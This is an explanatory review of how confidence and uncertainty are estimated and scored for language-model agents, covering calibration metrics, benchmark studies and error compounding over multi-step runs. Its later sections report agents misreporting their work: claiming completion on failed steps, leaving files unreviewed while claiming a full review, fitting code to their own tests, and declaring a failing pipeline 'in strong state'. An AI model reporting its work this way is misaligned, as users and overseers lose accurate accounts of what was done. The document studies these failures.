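# Uncertainty estimates in language-model agents: how they are trained and how they are used to judge runs

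## What is a confidence estimate, and how is it tested?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal over several steps. It calls tools, runs commands or clicks on a screen, then reads the result and chooses the next step. A confidence estimate is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely one of the agent's actions, an answer or the whole attempt is to be right. Meteorologists have scored such numbers since at least 1950, when Glenn Brier published a measure for weather forecasts that is now called the Brier score. Most research on language models applied the idea to single questions with single answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gathered 120 papers and found almost nothing about agents from before 2024. Agents tend to be overconfident, so a person who gives one a task needs some sign of trouble other than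 its final report.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence, though many papers treat one as simply the reverse of the other. Uncertainty is the spread of what the model might produce next. Confidence is a belief that one particular output is correct. Unlike the spread, that belief can be true or false, so it can be tested against the outcome. For example, if an agent is about equally likely to open either of two menus, and both lead to the right form, its uncertainty is high, but it should also have high confidence in whichever menu it picks.

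### One task in a web shop

WebArena is a collection of working copies of common websites on which researchers test web agents. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) gives the example of a shopping task in which the agent must change the delivery address of the user's most recent order to an address in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The agent receives the instruction and either a screenshot of the page or a text list of its elements. It then picks an action, such as clicking the account menu. The site returns a new page, which the agent uses to pick its next action. This agent loop repeats until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps.

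A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one attempt. Lin and colleagues write it as τ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ), a starting state followed by alternating actions and observations. The history hₜ is the part up to step t. The outcome Y is 1 if the run reached its goal and 0 if it did not. Trajectory reliability is the probability that Y = 1, and an observer can re-estimate it at every step from the history so far. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides the environment into a log of the interaction, which the agent sees in full, and the system's database, which it sees only in part and through its tools. In the shop example, the courier will use the address in the database, and a green "saved" message on the page is evidence about that address that is sometimes misleading.

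The agent has to open the order. *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces a WebArena order table in which the row for the latest order has two links in the same cell, "View Order" and "Reorder". Suppose the agent correctly decides to click "View Order". If it works from a screenshot, it must still turn that decision into coordinates, a task called graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. A click slightly to one side hits "Reorder" and starts a second purchase. Grounding uncertainty is doubt about whether the agent has located the right element.

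Decision uncertainty is doubt about whether the action is the right one, given that the agent has found the element. In the same table, the latest order's status is "Canceled", so the user might mean either that order or the latest one still on its way, and the agent can't resolve this by clicking more accurately. Decision errors also occur in tasks without a screen. In one task from *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service conversations, a customer who may have mistyped her address wants it checked and corrected on all her orders. The agent corrects only the order she happens to mention, which is for a jigsaw.

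Studies differ widely on which kind of error ruins more runs. *ElderBench* (2026) examined all 63 failed runs of a phone agent, AutoGLM, on 130 tasks. Two (3.2%) failed because the agent saw or executed something wrongly, and 36 because it misread intentions or reached the limits of what it could do. On the desktop data-science tasks of *DSAgentBench* (2026), grounding accounts for 97–98% of the failures of open-source agents, while models that ground better, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, fail through a mixture of terminal, code and reasoning errors. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes 11.9% of failures to grounding and 37% to gaps in knowledge and planning.

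Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies classify failures. That last study counts loops, in which an agent keeps repeating the same action, as a separate category (11.5%). *OSWorld-Human* (2025) attributes such loops in the agent GTA1 to grounding: in 23% of all its failures, the agent had a correct plan but kept trying with the wrong coordinates. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) resolves the ambiguity by attributing each failure to the earliest error that makes the run fail, instead of the most conspicuous later one. Even so, the gap between 3% and 98% is too large for classification alone to explain. The pattern within *DSAgentBench* seems believable, with agents failing on clicks unless they click well, in which case they fail on decisions. A confidence estimate that covers only the click would have missed nearly all of AutoGLM's failures.

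### Where the doubt comes from

Statisticians have long distinguished aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise or ambiguity in the task itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows. The uncertainty about the cancelled order is aleatoric because the request has two valid readings, so the agent should ask the user. If the agent doesn't know whether the shop lets customers change an address after payment, the uncertainty is epistemic, and the agent should look up the answer or hand the task over. Lin and colleagues add another source of uncertainty, unreliable tools and environments, which can't be detected by studying the model. For example, a page may have loaded only halfway or may show an old address from a cache. The agent should then reload the page or check the address elsewhere.

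One of these responses can't replace another. Reloading the page won't reveal which order the user meant, and asking the user won't fix a stale cache. A confidence of 0.6 doesn't show which response is needed, because any of the three problems could produce it.

An exact formula separates aleatoric uncertainty (irreducible noise) from epistemic uncertainty (the model's lack of knowledge), but it requires a population of models that fit the training data about equally well. The entropy (a measure of spread) of their pooled prediction equals the average entropy of their individual predictions, which counts as aleatoric, plus a term for how much the models disagree, which counts as epistemic. A deployed language model is only one model, so the disagreement term is zero and the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even where the model lacks knowledge. Researchers approximate the population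 with, for instance, several lightly fine-tuned versions of one model.

### Four ways to get the number

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability and then picking one. The product of the probabilities of the tokens it picked is the probability of the whole output:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens takes little extra computation, since the model computes those probabilities anyway. A variant is to show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the estimate. Both methods need access to token probabilities, which, as Oh and colleagues point out, most frontier models do not consistently provide. The product also falls as answers get longer. Thirty tokens at 0.98 each give 0.55, even though every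 token had a high probability, and averaging per token only partly corrects this. Probability is also split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires only the model's output. One asks the model the same question several times and uses the share of the most common answer as the confidence estimate, preferably after grouping answers by meaning. In *SafeGround* (2026) the samples are clicks: the model locates the same element several times, and the spread of the points measures its uncertainty. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) puts the computation this requires at roughly ten times that of a single click. Repeating whole runs takes more computation the longer they are, and in a live shop the repeats would place real orders.

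Agreement is also harder to judge between actions than between sentences. Lin and colleagues give the example of database queries that differ in text but return the same result, while an identical call can return a different result once the environment has changed. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model whose sampled answers to a mathematics question converge on the same mistake, while its internal state still shows signs of uncertainty.

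The simplest method is to ask the model for verbalized confidence, a number it writes along with its action or answer. This works with any model and needs almost no extra computation, so it is the natural choice for agents built on commercial models. However, nothing ties the number to the computation behind the action. Models tend to give high, round numbers that shift with the wording of the question, and Oh and colleagues argue that an agent's growing and often noisy record of earlier steps inflates them further.

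Developers who control a model's weights can train it to give better confidence estimates. For example, *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents HyperClick, a model that learns to state a confidence with each click. Such training often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and a reward function scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward.

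The remaining approach is to leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model to predict outcomes, using runs labeled as successes or failures. This predictor may be a probe, a small classifier that reads the agent's hidden states (the vectors inside the network). A probe adds almost no computation to a run but requires full access to the model. Other predictors read only the log of actions and observations, which an outsider can record. Either way, most of the effort goes into labeling runs beforehand, and the predictor learns from particular agents on particular tasks. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether such a predictor's probabilities still hold for a new agent. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can also judge actions in long runs with tools.

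Access to a model's internals often limits which scoring methods can be used, regardless of how good they are. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested 27 scoring methods for single clicks on open models whose internals they could read. On three commercial models behind an API, 8 of the 27 were usable.

### Ten runs, three sets of scores

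A confidence estimate is calibrated if its values match how often runs succeed. Of all the runs given 0.7, for example, seven in ten succeed. In symbols, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p, where c is the stated confidence and Y = 1 means the run succeeded. Discrimination means that successful runs get higher scores than failed ones, whatever the absolute numbers, and an estimate can have either property without the other.

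Three measures can be used to test confidence estimates. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups runs into bins by confidence, then averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and success rate across bins, weighted by the number of runs in each. The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)², where c is the confidence and Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

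Suppose an agent makes ten runs at changing the address and five succeed. Three methods score the runs.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all ten | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 on all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on the successes, 0.7 on the failures | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The first method is overconfident by 0.3 on every run. Its Brier score averages 0.04 for the successes and 0.64 for the failures. The second is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which runs to check. The third has the worst ECE, since runs given a confidence of 0.7 never succeed (a gap of 0.7) and those given 0.9 always do (a gap of 0.1). It is still the best choice, because a cut-off at 0.8 separates all the successful runs from the failed ones.

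The last two rows have the same Brier score for different reasons. The score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures, plus a constant that depends only on the overall success rate. Half the runs succeed, so the constant is 0.25. For the second method, the penalty and the credit are both zero. For the third, both are 0.25, so they cancel. A single Brier score therefore doesn't show whether a method is calibrated but fails to separate successes from failures, or ranks them perfectly but is miscalibrated.

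A bad scale is easier to fix than a bad ranking. For the third method, a correction fitted on labelled runs can map 0.9 to 1 and 0.7 to 0, which makes the method perfect on every measure. For the first method, the best possible correction changes 0.8 to 0.5, which still doesn't rank the runs. Fitting a correction requires enough labelled runs that resemble future ones. Kumar and colleagues found that some methods that use the model's hidden states ranked wrong clicks well but still had an ECE above 0.40 in several cases after correction.

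ECE is itself somewhat unreliable because it depends on the choice of bins. If one wide bin holds both 0.7 and 0.9, the third method's average confidence is 0.8 against a success rate of 0.5, and its ECE drops from 0.4 to 0.3 with no change in the scores. ECE is also affected by chance. If an agent's true chance of success is one half and a method assigns 0.5 to every run, its ECE would still average about 0.12 over many batches of ten runs, because ten runs seldom split evenly between successes and failures.

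The risk–coverage curve is closer to the problem of deciding which runs to accept. Coverage is the share of runs whose confidence is above a cut-off, and risk is the share of those runs that failed. Moving the cut-off traces the curve. The third method reaches 50% coverage at zero risk, whereas the two constant methods can only accept every run, at 50% risk, or none. If one of the five failures receives 0.95 instead of 0.7, AUROC falls to 0.8, because that run outranks all five successes and so reverses 5 of the 25 pairs. A cut-off at 0.8 then accepts six runs, one of which failed, for a risk of 17%. A stricter cut-off raises the risk, because the most confident run is the failure.

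Scores on real agents are much less clean. Oh and colleagues tested three confidence measures, two based on token probabilities and one verbalized, on runs by GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 in simulated retail and telecom support. The twelve AUROC values lie between 0.47 and 0.69, so several are close to chance. The values for Kimi-K2.5 in telecom are weak evidence either way, because it succeeded on 96.5% of those tasks, leaving very few failures to rank.

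These measures are harder to apply to agents than to single questions. Long runs fail more often and also accumulate more token-level uncertainty, so a score can look predictive when it mostly tracks length. The risk–coverage curve treats rejecting a run as harmless, but an agent that stops halfway may leave an order open with the old address deleted and the new one not yet entered. All the measures also require a value for Y. Someone can find it for a finished run by checking the shop's database, but the fourth click of fifteen often has no label, because whether it was a good click can depend on what the agent does afterwards.

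## Do agents know when they have failed?

Coding tasks are easy to label as solved or failed, because tests show whether an agent's change works. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used such tests to check how well agents predict their own success without being trained to do so. They randomly sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which each task requires changing a real software repository. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the sampled tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

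The estimate comes from a second agent, built on the same model and given read-only access to the repository so that it can't look up the test results. Before execution, this assessor sees only the task and the unmodified code. During execution, it reads the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reads the finished patch and estimates the chance that the patch is correct. In an adversarial variant, the assessor sees the same patch but is prompted to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving its estimate.

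| Model (success rate) | Estimate | Mean prediction | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | Review | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | Bug hunt | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | Review | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | Bug hunt | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
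| | Review | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | Bug hunt | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

All nine averages are far too high. After reviewing its patches, Gemini predicted 77% success on average, but only 22% of them worked. Its average before execution was 99%, which left almost no room to rate some tasks as harder than others. Predicting each model's overall success rate for every task would give a better Brier score than any row in the table. For Claude, predicting 27% every time scores 0.20, against 0.26 for the bug hunt. The corresponding scores are 0.23 and 0.31 for GPT, and 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini.

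On all three models, the estimates made before any work ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary review did, which is odd because the reviewer sees the patch as well as the task. But the evidence is weak. GPT's AUROC has a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.75 before execution and 0.46 to 0.70 after review. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that the individual differences aren't significant and that Gemini's figures rest on only 22 successes, but they find the agreement between models suggestive. It is only mildly suggestive, because three independent comparisons would all favor the early estimates by chance one time in eight, and these comparisons aren't fully independent, since the models worked on the same tasks. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch brought no clear benefit.

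The bug-hunting prompt improved calibration for every model, but it cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. When every estimate is too high, lowering them all improves calibration even if the model finds no bugs. GPT improved in this way, with its confidence falling by about the same amount on patches that worked (0.11) and patches that didn't (0.12). Claude's fell by 0.08 and 0.16, and Gemini's by 0.05 and 0.18, so the prompt may have helped those models find real flaws, although neither difference is significant (p = 0.09 and 0.18).

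For GPT, a correction fitted on labelled runs works better. Platt scaling, which uses an S-shaped curve, cut the ECE of the ordinary review from 0.42 to 0.01. The error would probably be higher on new tasks. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an ECE of about 0.04 on 100 tasks by chance, so the researchers presumably fitted and scored the curve on the same tasks.

Estimates made during the run drifted downwards. Claude's average fell from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, below its true success rate, and it fell more in runs that went on to succeed (46 percentage points) than in those that failed (38). Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point. The drift complicates the claim that bug-hunting gives the best calibration. GPT's ECE at the 75% checkpoint was 0.19, well below the 0.30 of the bug hunt, but only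 because its average estimate had fallen towards the true success rate. Its AUROC at that checkpoint was 0.53, close to chance.

### Why a second look helps so little

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, which then judges how the code looks instead of how hard the task is. In a task about a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the assessor estimated a 45% chance of success before execution, because the fix required the exact name of a Chromium setting, which it could not look up. After reading the patch, the reviewer found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. In another case, an ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a tidy one-line fix that also failed. The bug hunter gave that fix 25%, after following the data further and finding that a later function would drop the new field. These are selected examples, and in another from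 the same paper the bug hunter still gave 85% to a broken patch.

Models' favouritism towards their own work is another possible cause, but it may have had little effect in a test on 25 tasks. Both GPT and Gemini gave higher estimates to GPT's patches, and GPT succeeds more often. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own.

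*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a different explanation for overconfidence, which is that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. The paper compared three ways of prompting agents for confidence, and all three gave estimates that were too high. Commitment may well inflate confidence during a run, but it can't explain the inflated reviews of finished patches, because those reviewers started afresh and had no earlier choices to justify.

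The reviewers also could not try out the patch. Agents that can run code have better evidence, but they often produce it themselves. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 programming projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests that build on the agent's earlier code. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. An agent's own test follows the agent's reading of the specification, so it passes even when that reading is wrong. For example, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although the correct standard was in its workspace. In successful runs of the same steps, agents more often compared their output with something independent, such as a reference program or the original application.

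Agents can also explain away signs that their work has failed. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents the code and baselines from five recent machine-learning papers, withheld each paper's own method, and asked the agents to beat the baselines. An agent running GPT-5 beat them in 1 of 15 runs. In a separate run on a reinforcement-learning task, where the agent had a hint about the withheld method, it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. It made its optimistic remarks after changing code and launching jobs, before checking any results. In another run, a training log went about eight hours without updating. Claude Code noticed that the log had stopped, supposed that the file might be buffered, and kept waiting for a job that had crashed.

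This evidence is qualitative, but it shows that an agent can have the relevant facts available without changing what it does. Garikaparthi and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities or count how often confident remarks turned out to be right, and a cheerful remark in a transcript shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) found contrary evidence when it compared agents' stated confidence at the final step with its average over the first 70% of the run. Confidence rose by 15 points in successful runs and fell by 6 in failed ones, and the two groups diverged in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Kaddour and colleagues took their last mid-run estimate 75% of the way through the run, which may have been too early to detect this change. Their reviewers also saw the finished patch but not the run that produced it.

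### What agents report when they stop

Users usually see an agent's closing message rather than a probability. The message works as a confidence estimate with two values, since the agent either claims that the work is complete or admits to a problem. Zeng and colleagues labelled 2,157 such messages. Agents gave a clean report, meaning they claimed completion and named no shortcoming, in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed. Used as a score, the clean report has an AUROC of about 0.6, close to what Kaddour and colleagues found for probabilities. Steps with a clean report still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps.

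The pooled figure averages over large differences between models. A clean report from Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 26% of the time, compared with an overall failure rate of 43%, so its clean reports were informative. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, so its clean reports were barely informative. Opus 5.5 named gaps in 68% of its failed steps, while no model outside the Claude family did so in more than 37%. In about a quarter of failed steps, the agent listed specific defects and stopped anyway with a median of 66 minutes left, so lack of time explains little of this.

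An agent can make a false report even if its confidence estimate is accurate. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in each model's context. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Reporting the gap required no judgement about correctness, because the agent's own record showed which files it had opened. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that agents in simulated physical environments sometimes reported success after making no progress. The paper notes that these agents may have misjudged the situation, or that reporting success may be their default way of ending a run. An accurate confidence estimate would help with misjudgement, but an agent that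 reports success by default could do so whatever its estimate.

### The same task, run again

All these comparisons assume that the outcome of a run shows whether an agent can do a task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, 2026) ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in which a script checks the final state of the computer. Agent S3, running GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. On about 42% of tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

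The researchers examined three possible causes: randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions, and variation in the agent's plan. They ran each of 361 tasks three times per setting. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved all three times.

| Agent | Original | Cosmetic changes to the desktop | Clarified instructions | Clarified, plus a plan refined twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
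| GPT-5 (Agent S3) | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 42.4% |

Randomness in token choice does not fully explain why agents solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, because some tasks still varied this way when three smaller open models always chose the most likely token. This change raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Differences between desktops also matter. Changing the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icon theme and time zone reduced the number of tasks Claude solved reliably by a net 20. The drop for GPT-5 was not significant.

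Clarifying the instructions helped more. The instruction for one task was "Make Times New Roman the default Font", and the agent changed the default for the open document, but the checking script tested the default for the whole program. With rewritten instructions, GPT-5 gained a net 48 reliably solved tasks. When a simulated user explained what had gone wrong after each failure, with up to five retries, its share of solved tasks reached 63.2%, compared with 55.7% when it was told only that it had failed. Both the rewriting and the feedback drew on the checking scripts, so real users couldn't give such exact help.

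For the third factor, a model that was given the true outcomes of earlier runs compared the successes with the failures and wrote a plan for the agent to follow. This helped GPT-5 and Kimi, which suggests that some of their failures came from choosing a fragile approach. It didn't help Claude, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this is because Claude prefers to work through code, and the comparing model had trouble detecting changes made that way.

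Success on a given task is therefore better described by a probability p than by a yes or no. GPT-5 with the original instructions succeeded in 57.6% of runs, so the variance of a single outcome is 0.576 × 0.424 = 0.244. The part due to luck within a task is the average of p − p² across tasks, which is the chance that one run succeeds minus the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. Tasks solved in all three runs contribute 0.454 to that second chance, and tasks solved in two of the three can add at most 0.061. Luck then accounts for between 0.061 and 0.122 of the 0.244, or roughly a quarter to a half. Even someone who knew p exactly for every task couldn't predict that part before the run.

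The rest comes from differences between tasks, and self-assessment may mostly reflect those differences. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent to give better confidence estimates and found that it learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts would fail. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) replayed coding agents' runs and also found that most of the uncertainty was at the level of the task rather than the individual step.

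A single run is a noisy label for p, and the noise affects some measures more than others. Over 100 tasks, luck moves an average success rate by only 4 or 5 points, which is too little to explain the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found. The effect on AUROC is larger. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 30% chance on the others, a forecaster who knows these chances exactly gets an AUROC of only 0.70 against single runs. The 0.62 and 0.64 that GPT and Claude reached before execution may therefore be less poor than they look. This limit doesn't apply to a reviewer judging a finished patch, because the patch either works or doesn't, and a perfect reviewer would score 1.

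A success rate over many runs of a task is a better label than the result of a single run. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared models' predictions of success, made before acting, with their success rates over 32 attempts at each command-line task. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average prediction exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large open model, and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On one task both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once, but when it judged its 32 attempts afterwards, it rated 31 of them as successes.

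Repeating a run doesn't help when the checking script is wrong. One OSWorld task asks for five addresses in a document, but a faulty script accepts exactly three entries. Agents that listed five failed all three times, and they passed all three times after the instruction was changed to ask for three addresses. An agent that gave five correct addresses with a confidence of 0.95 would count as badly overconfident no matter how many times it repeated the run.

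## How does uncertainty build up over a run?

If every step of a run has to succeed and the steps are independent, the run's chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps. Twenty steps at 0.95 each give 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so an agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes just over a third of its 20-step runs. Multiplying also magnifies small errors in confidence. If the same agent's confidence is 0.99 at each step, it is overconfident by only 0.04 per step, but the product is 0.82, more than twice the true chance of success.

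Lin and colleagues treat this product rule as the naive way to turn step confidences into a confidence for the run. A cruder approach, which *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes as typical of existing methods, scores only the final action, even though a faultless final action can depend on a mistake made ten steps earlier. The product rule counts every step, but it can fail even when the confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated.

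### Two steps and one coin

Lin and colleagues use a coin flip to show that multiplying calibrated step confidences can give the wrong probability of success for a run. Suppose a run has two steps that must both succeed, and a single flip of a fair coin makes both succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 at each step is calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. If the first step instead succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the run never succeeds.

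For two steps, the missing piece is the correlation ρ between their outcomes. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each step succeeds, then

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin examples, the second term adds 1/4 when ρ is 1 and subtracts 1/4 when ρ is −1. For longer runs, even the correlations between every pair of steps don't determine the probability that the whole run succeeds, and the range of possible values becomes very wide. In the earlier example of twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time, 95% of runs succeed if the same 5% fail at every step. If every run instead fails at exactly one step, with the failures spread evenly across the twenty steps, each step still succeeds 95% of the time but no run succeeds.

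### The chance of failing next

There is a product that is always exact. Let λₜ be the chance that step t fails, given that all the steps before it succeeded. Then the chain rule of probability gives the reliability R of a run of T steps, however its steps depend on each other:

R = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_T)

When one coin flip makes both steps succeed or fail together, λ₁ is 1/2 and λ₂ is 0, because a success at the first step guarantees the second. The product (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) is then 1/2, which is the correct probability that both steps succeed. In the other example, λ₂ is 1 and the product is 0.

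The confidences an agent states may not be these conditional chances, since an agent at step ten may not know whether its first nine steps worked. In the web shop, a green "saved" message can appear even when the address never reached the database. Estimating λₜ from past runs is also difficult, because only runs with no failure before step t can be used. If 5% of clean runs fail at each step, a thousand labelled runs leave about 377 for estimating the rate at step 20 and about 81 at step 50.

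Lin and colleagues also derive how far the conditional chance of success at step k, qₖ = 1 − λₖ, differs from the ordinary success rate pₖ:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the share of runs that are clean before step k, and ρₖ is the correlation between being clean so far and succeeding at step k. The last factor grows as clean runs become rarer. With pₖ = 0.95 and a weak correlation of 0.1, a run that is clean so far has a 0.957 chance of succeeding at step k when 90% of runs are still clean, and a 0.979 chance when 36% are.

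If mistakes lead to further mistakes, failures at different steps are positively correlated. They cluster in the same runs and leave more runs without any, so multiplying the true success rates of the steps gives a figure that is too low. Error propagation therefore can't explain why an agent's multiplied confidences are far too high. A more likely reason is that the step confidences themselves are too high.

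### Overconfident steps or linked steps?

To compare the two effects, Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, chains of four unrelated questions from either GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or TriviaQA, a quiz collection. The model answered each chain either in one conversation or in four separate ones, with 150 chains for each combination of dataset and format. It stated confidences of 0.90 to 0.98 but answered only 73–79% of questions correctly. Multiplying its confidences gave an expected 65–91% of chains entirely correct, but the actual figure was 29–42%.

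Errors were measurably correlated only in the mathematics chains in a shared conversation (0.089, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.159). In these chains, the model's step confidences multiplied to 0.840 on average, the steps' true success rates multiplied to 0.372, and the fraction of chains that succeeded was 0.420. Overconfidence therefore raised the predicted success rate by 0.468, while ignoring the correlation lowered it by 0.048. The evidence for the correlation is weak, since it was the one positive result in four tests, with no correction for multiple testing. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger, since it appeared in every condition. A simple regression on the step confidences, with no term for dependence, cut the ECE for whole chains from 0.36–0.53 to 0.04–0.18, which also suggests that the step confidences were the main source of error.

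Each step in an agent's run can depend on earlier ones, unlike answers to unrelated questions. The same researchers therefore turned to ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores through text commands and reads what happens after each. They gave agents up to 50 steps per episode. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes across 134 games, and Llama-3.1-8B played 416. To label the steps, the researchers used an expert planner, which computes how many steps remain from any state. A step counts as correct if it doesn't lengthen the remaining plan. Another 96 Llama episodes were lost because the planner took too long.

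Under this label, the product rule clearly underestimated Qwen's chance of a clean run. At 20 steps, the success rates of the steps multiplied to 0.490, but the measured chance of a clean run to that point was 0.622. At 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. Some of that gap exists because errors collect in the harder games. Repeated attempts at the same game remove this effect by holding difficulty fixed. The correlation between one step's outcome and earlier ones is then only 0.035 for Qwen, with an interval that barely excludes zero, and 0.021 for Llama, with an interval that includes zero.

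Almost every step counts as good under the lenient label (96% of Llama's), which leaves little variation to measure. A stricter label, which requires a step to make progress, gives correlations of 0.395 and 0.265, both clearly above zero. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported in this one environment, but its size depends heavily on what counts as a good step.

### When a step can be repaired

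All the products above assume that one failed step ruins the run, but agents often retry a failed call or go back a page. In the shop, an agent that clicks "Reorder" by mistake may be able to cancel the new order and carry on.

The ALFWorld runs show roughly how wrong the assumption is. The first error came about 35% of the way through an episode for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and their average confidence in the action that caused it was 0.86 and 0.84, respectively. In about six in ten of these episodes, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, measured by the length of the remaining plan. Yet only 10% of Qwen's episodes with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Treating the first error as fatal would therefore have predicted the outcome correctly about nine times in ten, even though the agent often made up the lost ground.

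Episodes with an early error almost always failed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage, which left too few to finish the task. That is plausible, but hard games could also cause both the errors and the failures. Running the same games with a larger step budget would help separate the two explanations.

Another way to handle repair is to label a step successful if the task can still be completed after it, whether or not the step did what the agent intended. The mistaken "Reorder" click then counts as a success as long as the order can be cancelled. A step that achieves its own aim but makes the task impossible counts as a failure. Under this label, a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do, with no assumption about repair.

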